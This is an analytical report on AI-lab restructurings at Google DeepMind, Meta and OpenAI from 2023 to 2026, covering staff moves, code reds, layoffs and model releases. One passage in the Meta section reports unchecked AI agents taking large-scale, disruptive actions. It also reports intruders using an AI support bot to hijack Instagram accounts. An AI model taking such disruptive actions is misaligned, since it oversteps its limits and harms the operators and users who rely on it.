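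In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind the Gemini app, the successor to Bard, under Hassabis. Sissie Hsiao, who had launched Bard, still led the team. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to improve feedback between the app and the model, speed up the release of new models, and make post-training (the stages after pretraining, which shape how a model behaves) more efficient. Product engineers could keep doing much the same work, but the people who heard users' complaints now had the same boss as the people who could train the model to address them.

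In 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the additional job of chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into Google's products, and Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California. Sergey Brin, who had returned during the code red, urged staff in a February 2025 memo to come to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity. Google released Gemini 2.5 that spring and Gemini 3 in November. Gemini 3 was briefly ahead of every rival and prompted OpenAI's code red two weeks after its release.

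Gemini 3 came out 31 months after the merger. Lichtenberg links the restructuring to the model's success and to a rise of about 65 percent in Alphabet's shares by the end of 2025. The link to the model is reasonable, because one team with pooled compute built it. But Google also bought chips and hired researchers in those 31 months, so the merger can't fully explain the model's success. Alphabet's share price also reflects much more than the quality of one model.

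### 2026: missed dates and a late turn to coding

Google lost the lead within months. At its I/O conference in May 2026, it promised to release its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that date, another in mid-July, and a third by August, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Two people told Reuters that Google had delayed its next flagship after internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in coding and other areas. United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro.

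Google did release several smaller models in the meantime. The strongest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index of overall performance by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company.

A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025. Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were improving their models' ability to write software and carry out long tasks. If this is right, Google spent too long pursuing the goal set by its 2022 code red, when ChatGPT had made chat the obvious threat.

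Two sources gave Reuters a different but compatible explanation: limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with fewer resources. After the merger, the two laboratories no longer competed with each other for chips, but projects inside the merged laboratory still did, and training still competed with Google's products for the same chips.

In April 2026 Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that Google DeepMind had to move faster. He also sent its engineers a memo admitting that Gemini trailed Anthropic's Claude at coding, according to an article in The Information that the website Penchan relays. This account of the memo is second-hand, but it fits Reuters' account of the meeting. In May Vinyals described coding as the main focus of Gemini 3.5 Flash, so at least part of the organization had turned to coding, and a second engineer told Nolan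 in August that coding was in "big focus". Google was still behind, however. Staff can change their priorities within weeks, but collecting training data, building practice environments for reinforcement learning and training a large model with them take much longer.

### Burnout and departures

The same engineer who criticized the late turn to coding had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and warned that people burn out under constant pressure. All four current and former employees who spoke to Nolan said that having to catch up twice in under five years had hurt morale. Four accounts can't establish how common burnout was, but they show what can happen when a company declares an emergency without criteria for ending it. Google's original order was to run until May 2023, but three years later some of its staff were still working as if it were in force.

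Senior people were also leaving. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical leaders, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed Jumper.

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, estimates that Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The merger took place in the earlier quarter, so the starting ratio is far too high if Zeki counted Brain's staff as new arrivals at DeepMind. Nolan's account of the analysis leaves unclear whether it did.

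Zeki also found that specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2 percent of those who left and 15.6 percent of those who joined. If the company hired about two people for every one who left, it gained more of these specialists than it lost, although Nolan describes the figures as a net loss. It may still have lost experience, since a new hire is unlikely to replace someone who has led several generations of Gemini.

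The departures had several causes. Staff mentioned aggressive offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers disliked the move from open-ended science to products. Alex Turner, who had worked on the company's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over an agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. The merger had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions, the freedom to do research with no product in mind, but it doesn't account for all of the departures.

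Google disputed some of this. Its spokesperson told Nolan that people regularly move between technology companies, and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. The company accepted that it had to improve at coding and said its teams were focused on it. It declined to comment on Reuters' account of limited compute and disagreements among leaders.

### The reshuffle of August 2026

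On 5 August 2026 Hassabis handed over day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers, left that day to start a company with Google as a founding investor. Vinyals and the researcher Quoc Le joined them. Of the four technical leaders who had discussed Gemini's origins in the interview that spring, only Kavukcuoglu remained.

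Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture", including the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Three engineers saw the change as a shift of power from London to California and a further loss of independence. Google's spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

The reshuffle changed Gemini's management less than the new titles suggest. Five sources told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had already been responsible for model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had delegated Gemini to his deputies shortly after its launch in 2023. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would remain largely unchanged, though several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure.

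The teams that seemed most likely to be redirected were those whose leaders had protected research unrelated to Gemini. Google had not yet told these teams what would happen to their projects. Executives at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI models to businesses, hoped Kavukcuoglu's appointment would ease their disputes with DeepMind over chips. Decisions about projects and chips could affect researchers more than Hassabis's new title would, but their effects would take months to appear in a model.

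Outside observers disagreed about what would follow. SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip and AI analysts, argued in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, and blamed departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. Siegler wrote in *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep* that the loss of so much historic talent might help Gemini.

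On 30 September, eight weeks after the reshuffle, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, 9to5Google reported. The newsletter thezvi judged it a good model but not fully at the frontier. About two weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a new version of Artificial Analysis's index. Its lead rested on benchmark results because users could not yet try it, but SemiAnalysis's verdict still looks premature.

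Google had already said it was training Gemini 4 by 5 August, when Hassabis mentioned "great progress" on the model in his note. The main decisions about its design and data, and probably much of the turn to coding, therefore came before the change of leadership, so the dates don't support crediting the reshuffle with Google's recovery. Kavukcuoglu may deserve much of the credit, but for work he was already directing under Hassabis. The reshuffle could still have affected the last stages of training or the decision to release the models. Any effect on research should appear in the models that Google began to plan after August.

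## Meta's reorganizations of its AI groups, 2023 to 2026

Meta reorganized its AI groups more often than Google, which merged its two laboratories once and then spent three years adjusting the result. By August 2025, The Information had counted four restructurings at Meta in six months, according to Capital Brief. As far as outsiders know, Meta never declared a code red for any of its reorganizations, but most were likewise meant to help it catch up with a rival.

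| Date | What Meta changed | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Created a product group for generative AI | Dozens of employees joined from scattered teams |
| November 2023 | Broke up the Responsible AI team | Most members joined the generative AI group |
| January 2024 | Moved FAIR, its research laboratory, into the product organization | New reporting line for researchers |
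| January 2025 | Set up four "war rooms" to study the Chinese company DeepSeek | Temporary change of tasks |
| May 2025 | Split the generative AI group into AI Products and AGI Foundations | New managers, no job cuts |
| June 2025 | Created Meta Superintelligence Labs over all its AI teams | Highly paid outsiders formed a new laboratory |
| August 2025 | Divided Superintelligence Labs into four groups, including TBD Lab | AGI Foundations staff went to the other groups |
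| October 2025 | Cut about 600 AI jobs | FAIR, product and infrastructure teams shrank; TBD Lab kept hiring |
| March and April 2026 | Created Applied AI Engineering | Volunteers joined first, then compulsory transfers began |
| May 2026 | Moved about 7,000 employees to four AI organizations and laid off about 8,000 | Mostly engineers and product managers moved |
| June 2026 | Made work in the AI training roles voluntary | Some employees returned to their old teams |
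| September 2026 | Reorganized Applied AI | Some staff received requests to become managers again |

Until May 2025 Meta mostly regrouped people it already employed. That June it began hiring outsiders at very high pay for a small new laboratory called TBD Lab, and in October it cut its older AI teams but spared TBD Lab. In 2026 it moved thousands of its ordinary engineers into work that supports the people who build the models.

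### Regrouping the existing staff

FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) began in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. In the summer of 2022, Meta moved AI research into its virtual and augmented reality division, according to The Decoder's *Meta chief Zuckerberg creates AI unit for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp*. Meta's best-known AI researchers were therefore in the division that made headsets when ChatGPT came out a few months later.

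On 27 February 2023, 89 days after ChatGPT's release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new "top-level product group" for generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who had spent 16 years at Apple, would lead it and report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. The group was meant to get the latest technology into Meta's products faster, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). It began with "dozens of employees" from teams across the company, Fortune (2023) reported. They were a small share of Meta's tens of thousands of employees, and many in the group had presumably been working on generative AI already.

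Judged by the models Meta released, the regrouping worked well for about a year and a half. The new group had the big advantage of starting with a working language model, LLaMA, which FAIR had built and Meta had released on the Friday before Zuckerberg's announcement. The group released Llama 2 in July 2023, 141 days after the announcement, and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and a much larger version that July came close to the best closed models in Meta's own benchmark results.

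Some research at Meta suffered in 2023. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded a team of about a dozen scientists who used a language model to predict the shapes of proteins. The next month The Information described a feud over computing power between Meta research teams building competing language models, and reported that many of the researchers who wrote the LLaMA paper had left. Google had solved a similar problem by merging its laboratories, but Meta still had a research laboratory and a product group that both needed chips.

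In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR from the headset division into the organization run by Cox, a product executive who also oversaw the generative AI group that shipped Llama. Zuckerberg said he wanted to bring the two groups closer together to build general intelligence. FAIR kept its leader, Joelle Pineau, and its researchers did not have to change projects immediately. It is unclear how many changed their work as a result of the move.

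### The end of the Responsible AI team

Meta had a Responsible AI team from 2019 that studied the harm the company's AI systems might do, including whether they worked worse for some groups of people than for others. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team. Most members moved to the generative AI group and others to AI infrastructure teams.

Meta said the move would bring these employees closer to the development of its core products and technologies. A spokesperson said the company would continue to "prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the former members would still support such work across the company. Five months later, Pichai gave almost the same reason for moving Google's responsible-AI teams to Google DeepMind.

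The argument has some merit, as it does in Google's case, and Meta's team seems to have had little power to lose. Business Insider reported that layoffs earlier in 2023 had left little of the team, and that its proposals had to go through long negotiations before they were implemented.

But the new arrangement gave these people managers whose main task was to release generative AI. A member who spent half the week on bias tests in 2022 could spend the whole week on product features in 2024 without outsiders noticing. Google, by contrast, kept its responsible-AI teams together when it moved them. Meta did not publish how many people the change affected or how much of their time went to safety work afterwards, so we can't tell how far the reorganization redirected people from safety to capabilities work.

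### DeepSeek, Llama 4 and the split of May 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model and apparently cost far less to build. Within a week, The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms". Two groups studied how DeepSeek had reduced the cost of training and running its models, a third looked at DeepSeek's training data, and a fourth considered changes to Llama's design.

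This was the closest Meta came to a classic code red. Within days, it assigned people to an urgent question without changing their managers. Meta could move quickly because it already employed people who understood how to train large models, and studying a rival's published work doesn't require a long training run.

Improving a model already in training was much harder. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, wrote in a review of his year that Meta had asked him at the end of January to join an effort to rescue Llama 4. By then the company had made the main decisions about the model's design and pretraining data. Meta released the model on 5 April, which left him a little over two months. Tian's account covers only him and his colleagues, but it shows that Meta moved people from long-term research to an urgent product within weeks.

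Llama 4 got a tepid reception, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025). Meta had advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, but had earned it with an experimental version different from the one it released. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions for different tests, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had left Meta by then and had his own quarrel with the company, but the complaint about LMArena doesn't depend on his word. Meta also delayed Behemoth, the largest planned version of Llama 4. According to Capital Brief, the New York Times reported in August 2025 that Meta would abandon Behemoth after disappointing tests.

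Meta first responded by reorganizing again. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that on 27 May Cox divided the work between an AI products team under Connor Hayes and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Foundations unit under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. Hayes's team took the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other unit took the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed separate, and Meta cut no jobs.

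The new structure brought no new chips or experts and left most people with the same colleagues. It was meant to clarify who was responsible for what. Zuckerberg put a new organization on top of it 34 days later, so we will never know if it would have helped. By then most of the original LLaMA team had left. Business Insider counted only three of the LLaMA paper's 14 authors still at Meta that May.

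### TBD Lab

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that Fortune (2025) published. The organization took in FAIR and the existing model and product teams, and added "a new lab focused on developing the next generation of our models". Alexandr Wang became head of the organization and Meta's chief AI officer. He had founded Scale AI, which supplied AI companies with labelled training data, and joined Meta as part of a deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for a large stake in Scale.

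Zuckerberg also hired Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who had led the startup Safe Superintelligence. The new laboratory recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors. Wired reported offers worth up to $300 million over four years, although Meta disputed some accounts of its pay.

The decision to hire followed from Zuckerberg's view of research. He said that summer that he preferred "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head". If he was right, moving another 200 people onto Llama would have made Llama worse. A few people who had recently trained a frontier model elsewhere would already know which experiments were worth running, which Meta's own staff might need months to learn. The new hires would still have to learn Meta's software, but other staff could help them.

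Hiring on these terms had two drawbacks. Employees who had built Llama for a fraction of the pay now worked beside newcomers who had priority over them, and researchers who had just changed employers for money or excitement could do so again. At least two of the recruits returned to OpenAI after less than a month, according to Wired.

The older structure lasted only until 19 August, when Wang divided Superintelligence Labs into four groups. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* describes TBD ("to be determined") Lab as a small team under Wang that would train Meta's largest models. Friedman ran Products and Applied Research, and MSL Infra handled chips, data centers and developer tools. According to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, FAIR, under Rob Fergus, was to be an "innovation engine" for the whole organization, while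 LeCun led its long-term research.

Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, 84 days after it was created. DIGITIMES describes it as the former home of Meta's generative AI work. Its leaders, Al-Dahle and Frenkel, now reported to Wang, and Hayes had already left the AI products team to run Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter. All three leaders of the May structure had lost their groups within three months. A Meta spokesperson called the restructuring and an accompanying pause in some hiring "mundane". That may be true of the pause, but the restructuring took the next generation of models away from the people who had built Llama 4.

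None of the four groups had safety in its name or its publicly described task. Safety staff may well have worked in all of them, but the split made it even harder to trace what happened to the Responsible AI team's work.

### The cuts of October 2025

On 22 October Meta told about 600 Superintelligence Labs employees that they were losing their jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). CNBC reported that just under 3,000 people remained, so Meta cut about one in six of the lab's employees. The layoffs affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* that TBD Lab lost nobody and continued to hire.

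Wang's reason was that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, while a team of 40 has 780. Organizations avoid most of those conversations by dividing up the work, but work on a single large model is hard to divide because a change to the training data can affect everyone else's measurements.

This explains why Wang might have wanted a small team for each task, but not why Meta chose layoffs, since a company can also get small teams by splitting large ones. According to SiliconANGLE, an anonymous source told CNBC that Wang considered the organization bloated and that FAIR and the product groups were competing for compute. Layoffs permanently end such a dispute instead of just changing who has to decide it, as a reorganization does.

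Meta could instead have moved the 600 people onto its new models. It let them look for other jobs at the company during a notice period that ended on 21 November, but it didn't assign them to TBD Lab. The company evidently thought that outside hires would do the work better than existing staff, or that adding existing staff would slow the new hires down. Laying people off is quick for management, because nobody has to persuade a researcher to abandon a project or wait while she learns a new field. But the company loses the knowledge of those who leave, and the layoffs are a warning to everyone who stays.

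Tian was among those who lost their jobs. Nine months earlier he had put his own research aside to help with Llama 4. Employees who see that happen have good reason to hesitate the next time a manager asks them to drop their own work for an emergency.

The New York Times reported that in the same week Meta also dismissed staff who checked products for privacy risks, as it automated more of those reviews. They did compliance work rather than AI safety research, but their job included raising problems before a launch. Meta cut them while protecting the people building its largest models.

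LeCun announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Superintelligence Labs was spending most of its effort on language models. He might have left over that disagreement even if nobody had reorganized FAIR, but its new role supplying ideas to TBD Lab gave him less reason to stay. Pineau had left earlier in the year.

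Meta's executives still disagreed about priorities after the cuts. In December the New York Times reported that two longer-serving executives, Cox and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted the new models to improve Meta's feeds and advertising, while Wang thought the company should catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Meta later set up Meta Compute, which plans how the company obtains, manages and allocates its computing capacity. Mint's *Who is Santosh Janardhan?* names Gross and Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, among Meta Compute's leaders, along with Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure, who will leave in early 2027.

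### What the new laboratory shipped

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. That was 282 days after Zuckerberg's memo, about twice as long as the generative AI group took to release Llama 2. But the older group had a recent model to build on and faced weaker competition.

By August, Muse Spark ranked seventh on Artificial Analysis's index, level with Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's xAI and well ahead of Google's Gemini, according to Orosz in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. That was a real recovery after Llama 4, but Muse Spark was still some way from the top, where Meta had paid to be. Google's own delays also contributed a lot to Gemini's lower ranking.

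We can't credit the hiring alone for Meta's competitive model. Meta promised about $72 billion of AI investment in 2025 and expected capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, so the new researchers had much more computing power than the Llama team had in 2023. Meta also never gave the old team the same chips and the same freedom from other demands. We can conclude only that a company with a lot of money can replace the core of a weak research team and have a competitive model within about nine months.

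### Why Meta moved 7,000 people

The largest change came in 2026 and began as a plan to cut costs. In January, Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation) at his estate in Hawaii. They explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent and giving much of those teams' work to AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and more than 20 interviews. Meta confirmed the plan but said the 60 percent figure covered scenarios for certain teams and never the whole company. It also said one aim was to move staff into priority work such as producing training data.

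In March Maher Saba, a vice president under Bosworth, announced a new organization called Applied AI Engineering and invited volunteers. By 9 April Meta had worked with managers to pick out strong software engineers, and Saba had written that "the transfers aren't optional", according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). Employees called the transfers "the draft". Saba said the company was moving its strongest talent because Applied AI was one of its highest priorities.

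As a further inducement, employees who joined the initiative would be safe from the coming layoffs, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Meta told managers to stress that the initiative came "directly from Mark". Employees who refused to join could leave the company. A month later, Meta dismissed a tenth of its workforce.

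Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported that Janelle Gale, the head of human resources, told staff on 18 May that 7,000 employees would move to new AI groups. Two days later Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10 percent of its staff. It also closed about 6,000 open positions. In April Gale had written that the cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making" (quoted in Lorsch, 2026), presumably mainly data centers and chips. The night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg cancelled planning for a second round in November, for reasons Reuters could not determine.

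SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026) lists the four organizations as Applied AI Engineering, Agent Transformation Accelerator XFN, Central Analytics and Enterprise Solutions. The first two were to develop agents that could do tasks then done by Meta's staff. Central Analytics would measure productivity and analyze the agents' development, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*, while Gale had not yet explained Enterprise Solutions. The new groups had fewer layers of management than the rest of Meta, and in Applied AI about 50 people reported to each manager.

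### Who they were, and what they did

The Next Web's *Meta moves 7,000 people into AI roles* observed that Meta has not published a breakdown of the 7,000 people by profession. But most seem to have gone to Applied AI. News Ghana's *Meta's New AI Unit Nears Revolt Over Forced Transfers* reports that Wired described the unit's staff as roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article gave only about 2,000 for the same unit in May, probably because it appeared on the day of the layoffs, when Meta was still telling people about their transfers.

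The people Meta moved to AI training were overwhelmingly software engineers, largely from ordinary product and infrastructure teams. According to Orosz, those teams lost 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to AI training, on top of the layoffs. A few of the people who moved may have had research experience, but no published account mentions researchers from FAIR or TBD Lab among them.

Much of their new work was making training data. Improving a model's coding through reinforcement learning requires many programming problems, each with a way to check whether the model's solution works. An experienced engineer can start writing such problems almost at once. According to an internal note that Business Insider reviewed, Meta's models still could not match people at technical tasks such as writing software and needed more examples from real work.

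Companies usually buy this kind of data from contractors, and Wang had made his fortune supplying it. Zuckerberg told staff that Meta's own employees were far more capable than contract workers and would produce better data. He expected "a very big advantage" but admitted the idea was still a hypothesis, according to LatestLY's *Meta Layoffs*. Meta also installed software on employees' computers to record keystrokes and mouse clicks, so that agents could learn from them how to use a computer.

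Meta redirected people quickly and on a very large scale. About ten weeks passed between the creation of Applied AI in March and the memo on 7,000 transfers. Meta managed this partly because the new work needed little preparation. It could not have moved 7,000 engineers into designing new training methods at that speed, and doing so would probably have been useless, since there aren't enough promising experiments or spare chips for so many people.

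Many of the engineers hated the work. Several described it to Wired as "soul-crushing", and in June someone interrupted a livestreamed staff meeting to swear at a senior AI executive. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the tracking software. Many suspected they were training their own replacements, and Project OT shows they had good reason to. Zuckerberg wrote to staff that the company had made mistakes and would almost certainly make more.

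### The partial reversal

By 25 June, less than six weeks after Gale's memo, Meta had reversed itself and would "defer to each individual's choice" on whether to help with AI training, according to an internal memo described by Business Insider and cited in The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). TechSpot reports that some employees returned to their former teams and that Meta paused the tracking program. The number who returned is unknown. Their transfers proved temporary, although Meta had set no end date when the draft began.

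Letting people return to their old teams does not restore everything. Orosz talked with teams that had lost critical knowledge when their key engineers moved to AI training. He also spoke to seven senior engineers whom Meta had offered $400,000 to more than $1 million in shares to withdraw their resignations. One of them, who had been drafted into Applied AI, used Meta's offer to get a better one from Google and left. People who talk to a newsletter about resigning are not a random sample, but Meta had not made such offers before, so it was evidently worried about departures. In Meta's own half-year survey, the share of favorable answers fell from 74 to 55 percent.

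The draft also took experienced engineers away from infrastructure teams when those teams needed more help with problems that AI was creating. In April an internal post warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Major technical and security incidents rose 40 percent in a year, and staff spent 70 percent more time dealing with them. In June intruders used a new AI support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts. Infrastructure teams had reported signs of trouble as early as March, before the compulsory transfers, so the draft can't have caused all of these problems.

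Meta's trust and safety staff, called integrity teams, were in a similar position. They were already stretched before the layoffs and transfers, according to *The Pulse* (Orosz, 2026). Nobody has published figures for how many of them Meta laid off or transferred, or for how many people at Superintelligence Labs work on safety. None of the four organizations that received the 7,000 employees had safety as its stated purpose.

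The draft's effect on Meta's models is harder to judge. Orosz presents it as a sacrifice Meta made to restart its work on coding models and release Muse Spark. The draft can't have contributed much to the version released on 8 April, because Meta only began telling the first conscripts that week that they had to move. Data they wrote in May and June could have improved later versions. Meta has not published a comparison of models trained with and without this data, so Zuckerberg's hypothesis that his employees have an advantage over contractors remains untested in public.

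The agents did not improve as fast as Meta had assumed in Project OT. In July Zuckerberg told staff that over at least the previous four months their development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", though he still expected benefits within three to six months. By Meta's own figures, code changes to its internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 percent in a year, while changes that reached users as new or better features had risen only 36 percent. Meta had cut and rearranged its workforce based on a forecast about AI that was at least several months too optimistic.

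In September Meta asked some Applied AI staff who had become individual contributors to return to management, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026). Some managers were responsible for 50 people, which may explain the request. Meta was still recruiting outside the company for frontier research. In August it hired Luke Metz, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, for its superintelligence work, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

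## OpenAI's code red of December 2025

During OpenAI's code red, Altman encouraged people to change teams, and the company limited the emergency to eight weeks. Meta's transfers a few months later, in 2026, were compulsory and had no end date.

### What Altman ordered

Altman sent his memo on Monday, 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3, according to the dates in Business Chief's *Why Has Sam Altman Declared Code Red Over Google’s Gemini 3?* He had given staff some warning in a memo the week before, which forecast "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds", Goldman reported.

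OpenAI was in no immediate danger, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. But *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites Google's announcement that its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT's lead was larger than these figures suggest, because Gemini's monthly count includes people who opened the app only once or twice a month. The article also cites estimates by the web analytics firm SimilarWeb that visits to ChatGPT fell in November, for the second time that year.

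Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, answer a wider range of questions and adapt better to each user, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the memo. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo*, a full copy of the Bloomberg story, adds that The Information had reported two more goals, better image generation and better model behavior. OpenAI could pursue most of this through product engineering and post-training, without pretraining a new model, so eight weeks was a reasonable amount of time.

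To make room, Altman delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on Pulse, a personal assistant that OpenAI had unveiled a few months earlier. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* lists these projects. Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Some of these delays were potentially expensive because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, OpenAI was counting on advertising and online shopping for much of the revenue it needed to break even by 2030.

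### How many people moved

OpenAI had about 3,200 employees at the time, and there is no public figure for how many of them changed work. Altman encouraged temporary transfers and planned a daily call with the people responsible for improving ChatGPT. One of Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was asking some employees in advertising, agents and shopping to work more directly on ChatGPT, including by joining calls with the ChatGPT team. Employees could join those calls and still spend most of the day on their old projects, so it is unclear even from this account how much work OpenAI redirected.

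The employees it mentions were probably mostly product engineers. Advertising, shopping and Pulse were planned or existing ChatGPT features, so the people working on them already knew the product and would have needed little time to get up to speed. Researchers may have moved to image generation or model behavior, but no published account describes such a transfer.

An employee who worked on ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding products told Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted and that the code red was good for the ChatGPT team. This is plausible, but the employee's team was gaining resources, and the people whose projects Altman had just delayed may have felt differently.

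Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Bloomberg that in earlier code reds the leadership had explicitly instructed employees to drop lower-priority tasks. This is the best evidence that a code red at OpenAI makes people stop some of their work. One earlier code red was a response to DeepSeek, and at least one other was a response to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI said the December code red was longer than earlier ones because of the holidays.

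Altman declares code reds so readily because he thinks a company must fight a competitive threat early, like a pandemic, according to a person briefed on OpenAI's thinking. If he is right, some code reds will prove unnecessary, and staff who dropped their work for a false alarm may respond more slowly to the next one.

### GPT-5.2 and the new image model

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and in the week for which Altman had promised a new model. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo told reporters the company had been building the model "for many months". Executives also said that selected customers, including the legal startup Harvey and the note-taking company Notion, had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn infers that OpenAI had finished it before the code red. If "several" means at least three, the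 testers received it no later than about two days after Gemini 3's release.

Simo had an interest in saying this, but the memo supports her claim, since OpenAI must have had a working version by 1 December to compare it with Gemini 3.

Simo said the code red helped with the release but was not the reason the model came out that week. Developers often adjust a model while customers are testing it, and extra staff and chips help with final checks and with serving a new model to hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders can't tell how much of this happened in those ten days.

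By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.2 put the company ahead of its rivals again. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, the model equalled or beat human experts 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. If these results are taken at face value, OpenAI caught up with Google ten days after declaring the code red, with a model that did not result from it. But about two months later, a former employee told the Financial Times that Google and Anthropic had "consensus stronger models".

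On 16 December OpenAI released a new image model. *OpenAI releases new image model* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as part of OpenAI's race with Nano Banana, Google's popular image generator. Better images were among the goals of the code red, so this release is more closely connected to the memo than GPT-5.2 is. But it came only 15 days after the memo, so most of the work had presumably happened earlier. Work by newly transferred staff was more likely to appear in the second large product update, which OpenAI planned for late January.

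### The return of advertising and the end of the code red

Altman soon played down the threat in public. On 11 December he told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared" (Keegan, *Altman*). He expected to leave the code red by January (Windows Central, *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*). The company planned to end it in late January, when it released the update. Eight weeks from the memo would have been 26 January. OpenAI did not publish exit criteria like those Dischler had set at Google in 2019, such as a speed or growth rate that ChatGPT had to reach.

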